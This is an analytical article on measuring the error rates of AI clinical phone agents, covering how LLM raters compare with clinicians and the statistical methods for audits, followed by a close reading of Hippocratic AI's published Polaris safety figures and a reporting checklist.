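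### How well automated raters match clinicians

The rater in the example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, but real raters are often much worse at judging harm. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI systems on 300 hospital and teaching cases. The systems received each patient's information in stages and decided on tests and treatment at every stage. The study was itself a two-phase audit, in which a language model rated every decision for potential harm and clinicians then rated a stratified sample that included extra cases the model had marked as unsafe.

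The rater called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, and kappa was 0.21. These figures imply that the rater and the clinicians agreed on about 60% of decisions, when chance alone would produce 50%, and that the rater had a sensitivity of about 72% and a specificity of about 57%. A rater with that specificity would flag roughly 43,000 of the 100,000 calls in the example, which is too many for clinicians to review.

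*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, June 2026) found almost perfect agreement between a language model and physicians on another task: marking AI models' answers to questions about patients' health records as correct or incorrect. On 79 answers, the language model's marks matched the majority verdict of three physicians 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91.

The main difference is that Basu's rater had a reference answer, already written by a clinician, and only had to decide whether the AI's answer substantially agreed with it. The rater in the harm audit was given the final diagnosis and guidance from physicians, but it still had to predict what might happen to a patient if somebody followed the AI's decision, including anything the AI had left out.

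Clinicians also agree less about harm. The physicians in Basu's study had a kappa of 0.57 with one another. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors in a pilot for the harm audit, their kappa on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16. If clinicians disagree that much, a rater's apparent accuracy depends heavily on which clinicians it is compared with.

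Other studies fit this pattern. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a rater and trained annotators on 3,864 narrow scoring items. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a rater and two experts judged whether 100 counselling dialogues were harmful. They agreed on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

The scoping review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates between 66% and 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. As with human reviewers, these rates are not very informative when errors are rare.

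A rater's measured agreement with humans also depends on how researchers count matches. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) reports that a rater's verdicts about safety guidance matched at least one of two human annotators 92% of the time. The rater matched one annotator on 66% of conversations and the other on 76%, and the annotators agreed with each other only 57% of the time.

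### Strict raters and lenient raters

Automated raters can be too strict or too lenient. The rater in the harm audit was too strict, as was the one in *PatientAgentBench*, which scored the safety of patient-facing agents almost a full point lower than clinicians did. But the rater in the cancer study was too lenient. It gave its top grade to 69% of conversations, while people gave that grade to 48% after settling their disagreements.

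*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) also found that raters were too lenient. Afrasyab deleted part of a patient's message and checked whether AI models detected that information was missing. Four raters judged the models' responses appropriate in 66% to 84% of 50 cases, while the stricter of two independent clinicians judged them appropriate in 52%.

A biased rater can also distort comparisons. In Korom and colleagues' study of Nairobi clinics, clinicians who had the AI tool made 13% fewer treatment errors according to physicians, but 22% fewer according to an automated rater. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt meant to stop medical AI from giving overconfident answers. The prompt cut unsafe answers by 25 percentage points according to one rater and by 13 according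 to another.

Auditors need to validate an automated rater on their own calls and for each kind of error. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared automated raters with people on telecom and retail calls, and found that a rater's reliability depended on which quality it was scoring and how the researchers had set it up.

Sensitivity is the hardest thing to measure because a random sample contains few errors. Using only errors the rater has already flagged would give a sensitivity of 100%, however many it had missed. Afrasyab's study of the prompt had too few unsafe answers, so it added 72 answers from situations likely to produce unsafe ones, chosen without looking at the rater's verdicts. Measured against clinicians' judgments, the main rater had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 55%. Call auditors could similarly test sensitivity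 on seeded calls, or on errors found through complaints and hospital records.

### Why a general check fails

Hippocratic AI tried to find errors by asking a model, in effect, "did we make a mistake?" In *Why a Frontier Model Isn't Enough*, Parikh (2026), the company's chief product officer, reports that this did not work. He says the checking model has the same error rate as the original because it has to solve the same problem. He gives no figures for the failed check.

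An automated checker can be useful even if its error rate is the same as the agent's. If the agent made mistakes in 2% of calls and the checker independently missed 2% of those, only 4 mistakes in 10,000 calls would get through. The check fails if the checker tends to make its mistakes on the same calls as the agent.

According to Parikh, a successful check needs either a smaller problem or a smarter model, which is usually slower. A smaller problem means a yes-or-no question about a specific fact the model can verify. Hippocratic AI uses both. One model checks the agent's actions, such as booking an appointment, during the call, and a slower one reviews the call several times afterwards.

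Parikh describes a patient who asked for a neurology appointment after being struck by lightning. A rater set up to check whether the agent handled the booking correctly could pass such a call even if the agent had ignored the emergency. A narrower check for whether the patient mentioned a recent injury would probably flag the call. But somebody has to think of each narrow check in advance, so these checks can miss errors that nobody expected.

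### Auto Review

In *Auto Review*, Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025) tested narrow checks on live calls. Their company, Infinitus, uses an AI agent to phone insurers and find out what a patient's plan covers. During the call, the system records details such as the name of the insurer's representative and the patient's group number. Three of these details were wrong 10% to 13% of the time. Auto Review checks them after the call, approving some and sending the rest to a human.

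The researchers tried two screening methods. In the first, a model checks the value the live system recorded against the transcript. In the second, the model extracts the value from the transcript without access to the recorded value, and software compares the two.

The best overall scores came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 that used the first approach and a transcript that another model had tried to correct. For representatives' names, its precision was 92% and its recall 99.9%. Precision here is the share of approved names that were correct, and recall is the share of correct names that it approved, so the high recall doesn't mean that it caught nearly every error. About 89% of the names were already correct, so approving every name would have given a precision of about 89% and a recall of 100%.

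The published figures make it possible to estimate how many wrong names each method caught, assuming that the test calls had the same error rate as the dataset:

| Method for checking names | Names sent to a human | Wrong names caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, judging the recorded name | 3% | 28% |
| XGBoost, a statistical model, judging the recorded name | 38% | 75% |
| Gemini, finding the name itself | 58% | 91% |

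The model with the best overall score would be the worst of the three for screening, because it lets through nearly three-quarters of the wrong names. It does save the most human work, which is partly what Infinitus wanted. These figures don't include the further checks in the company's full system.

Finding the value independently seems promising for clinical audits. Before seeing the agent's summary, a rater could list the symptoms the patient reported, and software could then flag any differences between the two. This would produce many false alarms, as it did for Auto Review, so the method would suit a few critical facts better than the whole call.

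### Prediction-powered inference

A two-phase audit uses the rater only to choose calls. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the rater's verdicts in the estimate. The rater scores every call, and clinicians review a simple random sample to measure how far the rater is off:

R̂ = F − (f − y)

The corrected estimate of the error rate is F + (y − f), where F is the share of unreviewed calls that the rater flags, f is the share of reviewed calls that it flags, and y is the share of reviewed calls in which clinicians find an error. If the rater flags 17.6% of unreviewed calls, but in the reviewed sample flags 2.4 percentage points fewer calls than clinicians do, the corrected estimate is 20%. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference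 estimator".

The estimate is unbiased however bad the rater is, but it isn't always precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which simplifies to:

Var(R̂) = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (R − p)²]/m

Here p is the share of calls that the rater flags, R is the true error rate, and d is the share of calls on which the rater and the clinicians disagree. The rater alone scores n calls, and clinicians review m. With clinicians alone, the variance would be R(1 − R)/m. When n is large, the method therefore helps only if d is less than roughly R(1 − R). For a rare error, this is almost equal to R, so the rater and clinicians must disagree less often than errors occur.

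Take the rater from the earlier example, with 5,000 randomly chosen calls reviewed by clinicians out of 100,000:

| | Minor errors in 20% of calls | Harmful errors in 0.05% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls on which rater and clinicians disagree | 5.6% | 1.97% |
| Standard error, clinicians alone | 0.57% | 0.032% |
| Standard error, prediction-powered | 0.35% | 0.20% |
| Standard error, tuned version | 0.34% | 0.031% |

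The method works well for minor errors, narrowing the 95% interval from about ±1.1 percentage points to ±0.7. Without it, clinicians would have to review nearly 13,000 calls instead of 5,000 to get the same precision.

For harmful errors, the standard error becomes more than six times as large. The rater raises 1,960 false alarms and misses ten of the 50 harmful errors, so it disagrees with the clinicians about 40 times as often as a harmful error occurs. The false alarms therefore add much more random variation than the harmful errors do.

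The tuned version, called PPI++, prevents this by multiplying the rater's contribution by a factor λ, estimated from the reviewed calls:

R̂ = y + λ(F − f)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 removes the rater's influence. The best λ here is about 0.02, because only 2% of flagged calls contain a harmful error. The resulting estimate is almost the same as the one from clinicians alone, and its variance is only about 1.5% smaller.

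Even that small gain may disappear, because the auditors have to estimate λ from a sample with very few errors. Mani and colleagues show that if the sample is too small for the quality of the rater, the tuned version is less precise than using human labels alone. The uncertainty in λ roughly cancels the gain here, according to their formula for the version that splits the sample in two. In the simpler version without splitting, the calculated interval is always narrower than the one from human labels, even when the estimate is worse. In one of their experiments with 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

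Removing the false alarms would make the estimate more precise, but missed errors would then limit the precision. Suppose a better rater flagged only the 40 real errors and still missed ten. Prediction-powered inference would halve the standard error compared with using clinicians alone. But there is a 60% chance that the 5,000 reviewed calls would include none of the ten missed errors. The rater would then appear to have made no mistakes, so the correction and its estimated standard error would both be zero, just as the Wald interval has zero width when reviewers find no errors.

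*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) makes the related point that a better rater reduces the human review needed but doesn't remove the statistical problem. In the two-phase example, most of the gain comes from choosing which calls clinicians review. Prediction-powered inference lacks that advantage when it uses a simple random sample.

### Correcting for a rater's sensitivity and specificity

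Auditors could instead correct the rater's results with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, as they can for human reviewers. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples this estimator is less precise than prediction-powered inference when both use the same reviewed calls. It also divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it becomes unstable when the rater is poor. For the rater in the harm audit, that divisor would be about 0.3, so any mistake in the estimated specificity would be more than tripled in the corrected rate.

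A hospital that updates its agent should validate its rater again before using the Rogan–Gladen method to compare the old and new versions, because a rater's accuracy can change with the model it rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that on biology questions, the sum of one rater's sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Using one model's correction for both could lead to the confident but wrong conclusion that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

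### Errors that the agent and its rater share

A rater is most likely to miss an error if it has the same information and weaknesses as the agent. The most obvious shared weakness is reliance on the transcript. Even a very capable model would probably pass Mrs Lind's call if it read only the transcript.

Giving the rater the recording may not solve this. Qamar and colleagues tried a version of Gemini that could listen to the calls, and it made mistakes similar to those of the speech-recognition software, such as adding or dropping digits in long numbers and replacing rare names with more common ones. They had more success giving a text model ten possible transcriptions of what each speaker said. In Mr Harris's call, "calf" might have appeared among the alternatives to "cuff", which would have given the rater a reason to flag the call.

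Using models from the same company to handle calls and to screen them may create another shared weakness. In Afrasyab's study of missing information, four raters each judged answers from four models, including one from the rater's own provider. After adjusting for each rater's general leniency, raters still tended to score their own provider's model more favourably. For GPT-5.5, this raised the chance of a favourable verdict by about 10 percentage points. Excluding ratings by a model's own provider changed which model seemed to give overconfident answers least often. With only four providers and 50 conversations, the size of this effect is uncertain.

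Adding more raters doesn't help with mistakes they all make. Such mistakes also undermine a common way of estimating how many errors remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times, and auditors can do the same with two raters. Suppose ten of the 50 harmful errors don't show in the transcript, and each rater independently finds 36 of the other 40. The two raters will have about 32 errors in common. The standard calculation, 36 × 36/32, gives a total of about 40 errors. It accounts for the visible errors that both raters missed but leaves out all ten invisible ones.

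An automated rater can also become less useful as the agent improves. If developers fix the errors the rater finds, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones it can't detect. This problem exists from the start if the model used as the rater already checks the agent during calls. It will have prevented many of the errors it can detect, so running it again afterwards will find few of the rest.

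Clinicians who review a random sample of unflagged calls can find shared errors only if they have information the rater lacked, such as the recordings or the patients' records.

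## Reading a published audit: the Polaris figures

Mukherjee and colleagues described Polaris 4, the system behind Hippocratic AI's phone agents, in an April 2026 paper. They say its clinical error rates come from retrospective audits of live patient calls, and they report that 99.9% of connected calls contained no error and none contained a harmful one. A hospital considering buying the agent can check much of this with simple arithmetic on the published figures.

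| | Polaris 3 | Polaris 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 99.38% | 99.90% |
| Wrong, but no harm | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Minor harm | 0.07% | 0% |
| Severe harm or death | 0% | 0% |
| Error rate, labs and vitals | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Error rate, medication | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Error rate, escalation | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Calls escalated | 3.40% | 0.77% |

"Labs and vitals" are laboratory results and measurements such as blood pressure. The paper's opening table lists the error rate for these as 0.01%, presumably because of rounding. The three specific error rates for Polaris 4 add up to 0.085%, which is most of the 0.10% total if they all count errors per connected call. Escalation errors make up more than four-fifths of that 0.085%.

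### The missing details

| What an auditor needs | What the paper gives for clinical errors in live calls |
|---|---|
| Number of calls reviewed | Nothing |
| Sampling rule | Nothing |
| Reviewers | US-licensed nurses and physicians, but not how many or who employed them |
| Material reviewed | Transcripts, escalation logs, incident reports and verified safety events |
| Agreement between reviewers | Nothing |
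| Confidence intervals | Nothing |

The rest of the paper doesn't fill these gaps in the sections on safety and evaluation, but it does give some of the missing details for other tasks. For example, the form-filling audit used a random sample of calls, and people corrected at least one field in 0.58% of them in one period and 0.44% in another. The company may have chosen calls just as carefully for its clinical audit, but readers can't tell.

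Mukherjee and colleagues write that the 99.9% figure applies "across all connected calls", but clinicians almost certainly didn't review every call. The paper mentions more than 10 million patient calls, and reviewing that many at 15 minutes each would occupy about 1,700 people for a year. Automated raters score every call, but the paper describes them as judging qualities such as tone, empathy and adherence to policy. The phrase therefore probably describes the calls that the rate is meant to represent.

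The error rates suggest a minimum size for the audit. The rate for labs and vitals is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If that rate is per call, reviewers must have checked roughly 20,000 calls even if they found only one error, and the 95% interval for one error would run from about 0.0001% to 0.028%. Estimating such a low rate to within ±50% would take about 300,000 calls. If the rate is instead per decision about labs or vitals, the same number of checks could come from far fewer calls.

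The paper's description of retrospective review doesn't mention recordings, and reviewers who had only the transcript would pass Mrs Lind's call. The stated purpose of these reviews is to find new kinds of error. Incident reports and escalation logs suit that purpose, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Errors outside the 99.9%

A call can apparently count as error-free even if the agent gets something important wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues report that in 0.49% of audited scheduling interactions, the agent told patients an appointment was booked when it wasn't. The rate was 0.13% once software checked bookings during the call. Together with the form-filling errors, these false confirmations show that the 0.1% can't include every kind of mistake. It seems to include only wrong clinical advice and decisions.

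That is a reasonable definition, but a patient who wrongly believes a follow-up is booked may go without care. According to the paper, slower checks caught the remaining false bookings within minutes, so staff could call the patient back. The launch announcement, *Polaris 4* (Mukherjee, 2025), put booking errors at 0.01%, a thirteenth of the later 0.13%, though the two figures may count different things.

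### How many urgent problems the agent could have missed

An escalation error rate of 0.07% can mean that the agent missed a much larger share of the calls that needed escalation, because few calls do. The agent escalated 0.77% of connected calls in August 2025, counting both immediate transfers and calls that needed human review within 24 hours. If every escalation was necessary and every escalation error was a miss, then 0.84% of calls needed escalation, and the agent missed about 8% of them (0.07/0.84).

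The true share could be much lower, because some of the errors may have been needless transfers. Reviewers also graded every error as "no harm", but the paper doesn't specify whether they were judging potential harm or what actually happened to the patient. That grade would be strange for missed emergencies if they were judging potential harm, though a missed blood clot could still get it if they were judging the actual outcome.

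The share could also be higher than 8% if needless escalations don't count as errors. In Utah's prescription pilot, physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious. If the same were true here, only about 0.6% of calls would have needed escalation, and the agent could have missed 12% of them.

Polaris 3 has almost the same ratio. Its escalation error rate of 0.32% and escalation rate of 3.40% give a maximum of 8.6%. Between the two versions, the escalation error rate fell by 78% and the escalation rate by 77%, so the lower error rate may only mean that fewer calls involved an urgent problem.

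Another explanation, from Mukherjee and colleagues, is that better follow-up questions reduced unnecessary escalations. If that accounts for most of the fall from 3.40% to 0.77%, more than 2% of calls under Polaris 3 ended in a needless escalation. Yet Polaris 3's escalation error rate was only 0.32%. Unless that rate came from a different set of calls, most needless escalations can't have counted as errors, which makes it more likely that the errors were missed escalations.

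Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* reports that, on the company's own benchmark of calls chosen to test escalation, Polaris 4 handled 95.56% correctly and Polaris 5 handled 99.75%. Polaris 4's error rate of 4.44% on these calls is more than 60 times the published 0.07%, but the two rates are compatible because most live calls don't require a difficult escalation decision.

The 95.56% figure may also understate the complete system's performance. Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* lists Polaris 4 only as a main model, without the specialist models that check its output. Part of Polaris 5's improvement over Polaris 4 could come from testing it with those models switched on.

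### 115 million interactions, 10 million calls

The paper's abstract mentions both 115 million "live patient–AI interactions" and 10 million patient calls, without explaining the difference. The company's website shows that the difference can be large. Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* lists more than 323 million interactions and more than 31,000 patients whom the agents escalated to nurses. If 0.77% of those interactions had led to an escalation, there would have been about 2.5 million.

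At that rate, 31,000 escalations would correspond to about 4 million connected calls. If the company counts only immediate transfers, which made up 0.26% of calls, the total would be about 12 million. Both figures are rough because the escalation rate changed over time. Most of the 323 million interactions clearly weren't connected calls and may include unanswered calls and text messages, so they don't amount to 323 million chances to make a clinical error.

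The 10 million calls may also come from several versions of the agent. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* reports 1.85 million patient calls by Polaris 1 and 2. If the total includes those calls, the 99.9% figure for Polaris 4 can't describe all 10 million.

### Comparing Polaris 4 with earlier versions

The figures for Polaris 3 (99.38%) and Polaris 4 (99.90%) seem to come from different kinds of call, so they may not show a real sixfold reduction in errors. The figures for Polaris 2 and 3 match those in *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, where clinicians played the patients. The Polaris 4 figure supposedly describes live calls.

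Switching from test calls to live calls could lower the error rate even if the agent stayed the same, because testers bring up more clinical problems than patients do. In the company's scheduling calls, 2.74% of patients mentioned a symptom. If one live call in six were as demanding as a test call and the rest posed no clinical difficulty, Polaris 3 would also have scored about 99.9%.

Readers can easily miss the switch because Hippocratic AI has described the calls inconsistently. It referred to the 307,038 calls in the 2025 study as "test calls" in the Polaris 3 announcement, but as "real patient calls" on its *Clinical Research* page.

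The figures for Polaris 1 changed between the two papers:

| Polaris 1 | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 96.79% | 93.23% |
| Minor harm | 1.32% | 1.83% |
| Severe harm | 0.06% | 0.32% |

The 2026 paper gives no reason for the change. Its authors may have regraded the calls or included different ones. The error rate fell 32-fold between Polaris 1 and Polaris 4 according to the 2025 figures, and 68-fold according to the 2026 figures.

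At least one figure for Polaris 4 appears to be old. The paper reports a 2.0% error rate for clarifying what a patient said, down from 16.3% with standard commercial speech recognition. The company published the same two numbers in March 2025 as the improvement from Polaris 2 to Polaris 3. Four other speech error rates in the paper also match that announcement exactly. The 2026 paper credits the improvement to the company's own speech-recognition system, but the Polaris 4 announcement says Polaris 3 used off-the-shelf software, so at least one of these descriptions must be wrong or incomplete.

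### Comparing it with GPT-4o and human clinicians

In the 2026 paper, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has error rates of 18.0% for labs and vitals, 10.9% for medication and 15.0% for escalation. The table's heading describes these as results from real conversations. It seems unlikely that the company let GPT-4o advise its patients, so how did the company get these error rates?

*Polaris 2.0*, an earlier post by Mukherjee, describes how the company tested rival models. A language model played the patient and brought up planned situations, such as taking several Advil tablets after dinner, and nurses marked each reply as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's newer figures may come from a similar test. If so, they are error rates per difficult question and shouldn't be compared with an error rate per ordinary call. Alternatively, the company may have replayed live conversations through GPT-4o, which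 would be a fairer test.

The same doubt applies to the company's own main model. Without the specialist models, it made escalation errors 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the full system. This hundredfold difference would mean the specialist models are remarkably effective if both figures came from the same calls. Otherwise, much of it could come from the choice of calls.

Human clinicians gave correct advice 81.16% of the time, according to the paper. Another 14.72% of their answers were wrong but harmless, and 4.12% could have caused minor harm. Licensed physicians and nurses did the grading, and the paper describes the tasks as equivalent. It doesn't give the number of clinicians or calls, or state whether the clinicians could look things up. A nurse answering from memory would probably do worse than the same nurse at work with a drug reference open.

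If the clinicians also took part in test calls, the natural comparison is with Polaris 3's 99.38%. The AI would still have a large advantage, provided both faced the same questions. The table lists a severe harm rate of zero for both human clinicians and Polaris 4.

### What zero harmful errors can mean

The company's evidence about severe errors is easier to assess for test calls than for live ones. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the final version in their test programme gave correct advice in 99.58% of calls, with a 95% interval of 99.53% to 99.63%. They don't say how many calls that version handled, but the width of the interval gives a rough answer:

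n ≈ 1.96² × 0.9958 × 0.0042 / 0.0005² ≈ 64,000

Because the published limits are rounded, the true number of calls could be from about 53,000 to 79,000. None of these calls contained an error that risked severe harm or death, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 1 in 20,000. If the test calls were representative of live calls, there could be up to about 500 such errors in 10 million live calls.

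Live calls are probably more routine, so the actual number could be much smaller. But the bound holds only if the clinicians playing patients flagged every severe error. If they flagged only 70%, the bound would be nearly 700.

For live calls, nobody outside the company can calculate a bound without knowing how many calls the reviewers checked. The possibilities differ enormously:

| Live calls reviewed, none with a harmful error | Upper bound | Harmful errors this allows in 10 million calls |
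|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 250,000 (2.5% of 10 million) | 0.0012% | 120 |

The zero may also reflect how few errors of any kind the reviewers found. For Polaris 3, about 11% of errors in test calls could have caused harm. If that share were the same for Polaris 4, reviewers who found ten errors would have a 30% chance of finding no harmful ones. They would need to find about 25 errors to reduce that chance to 5%, which would mean reviewing about 25,000 calls at an error rate of 0.1%.

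### The company's case

Hippocratic AI has nevertheless published a great deal of evidence about its agent. Its website now gives totals of 7,700 clinicians and 775,000 test calls. Most of the published test-call rates have confidence intervals, including the final version's rate of 0.08% (0.06% to 0.11%) for errors that could cause minor harm.

The company also published results for the first version it tested, in which 0.33% of calls contained an error that risked severe harm and 0.05% contained one that risked death. The intervals imply that this version handled roughly 13,000 calls, so about six or seven contained an error that risked death. Since the reviewers found these errors, they would probably have found some in later versions if such errors had been equally common there.

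The escalation benchmark shows that the company can report reviewer agreement. Three nurses separately labelled each of 3,400 call transcripts, and a senior clinician settled the cases where Fleiss' kappa fell below a preset threshold. Polaris 5 scored 99.75% (interval 99.54% to 99.87%), which is consistent with eight or nine errors in 3,400 transcripts. The benchmark can't show how often live calls go wrong, because the company selected the cases. It also leaves out mishearing, because it uses transcripts. Publishing the same details for a random sample of live calls would answer most of the questions about the 99.9% figure.

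A live error rate of around 0.1% is also plausible, because the final test version gave wrong advice in 0.42% of calls and live calls are probably easier on average. The missing details make the 99.9% figure hard to verify, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong.

### Newer figures for Polaris 6

A hospital buying the agent in December 2026 would probably get a newer version than Polaris 4. Pennic reports some live-call results for Polaris 6 Ultra, which the company announced on November 2. In 2,778 live calls that clinicians reviewed, misheard medications or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls.

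The number of calls lets readers judge how precise the rates are. A rate of 1.19 per 100 fits 33 mishearings in 2,778 calls. No whole number of mishearings in 2,778 calls gives 0.20 per 100, so that rate may come from only some of the calls. If it instead represents about six mishearings in the full set, the 95% interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.47 per 100. The improvement therefore looks real, although Pennic doesn't explain how the company chose the calls.

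The new speech-recognition software also uses the patient's medical record to help interpret speech. This should help with unusual drug names, but it could bias the software toward words that match the record. Auditors could check this by listening to calls in which patients contradict their records, for example by saying that they have stopped a medicine.

For overall safety, the company's website gives Polaris 6 a score of 99.90% correct advice, 0.10% wrong but harmless, and zero in the three harm categories. The April paper gave exactly the same figures for Polaris 4. The website lists them under a heading about test calls, whereas the paper attributed them to live calls. A buyer should ask whether anyone measured Polaris 6 separately, although two versions could get the same score by chance.

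The score also can't include every mishearing, because the rate for medications and symptoms alone is 0.20 per 100 calls, twice the total error rate of 0.10%. Presumably, a mishearing counts only if it leads to wrong advice.

### A reporting checklist

A published audit of live calls should give:

1. The agent's version, the dates, and the number of connected calls in the sampling frame, with any exclusions.
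2. The sampling rule, the number of calls drawn, and the number that reviewers couldn't assess.
3. The definition of an error, including whether needless escalations count, and whether the harm grades describe actual or potential harm.
4. Who the reviewers were, who paid them, and whether they listened to recordings.
5. How many calls two people reviewed separately, how many both flagged, how many only one flagged, and how they settled disagreements.
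6. The number of errors as well as the rate, with a confidence interval or upper bound.
7. The number of at-risk calls and the error rate among them.
8. For every comparison, whether both sides handled the same kind of call under the same rules.

Most of this fits into a short paragraph. An invented example might read:

"In March, version 4.2 handled 412,000 connected calls. We drew 3,000 at random, excluded none and reviewed them all. Two nurses from outside the company listened to each recording separately. Both flagged 5 calls for potential harm, and another 9 were flagged by only one of them. A physician listened to all 14 and confirmed 2 harmful errors (0.07% of the sample, upper bound 0.21%). In 31 calls the patient reported an urgent symptom, and the agent missed one of them (3%, upper bound 14%)."
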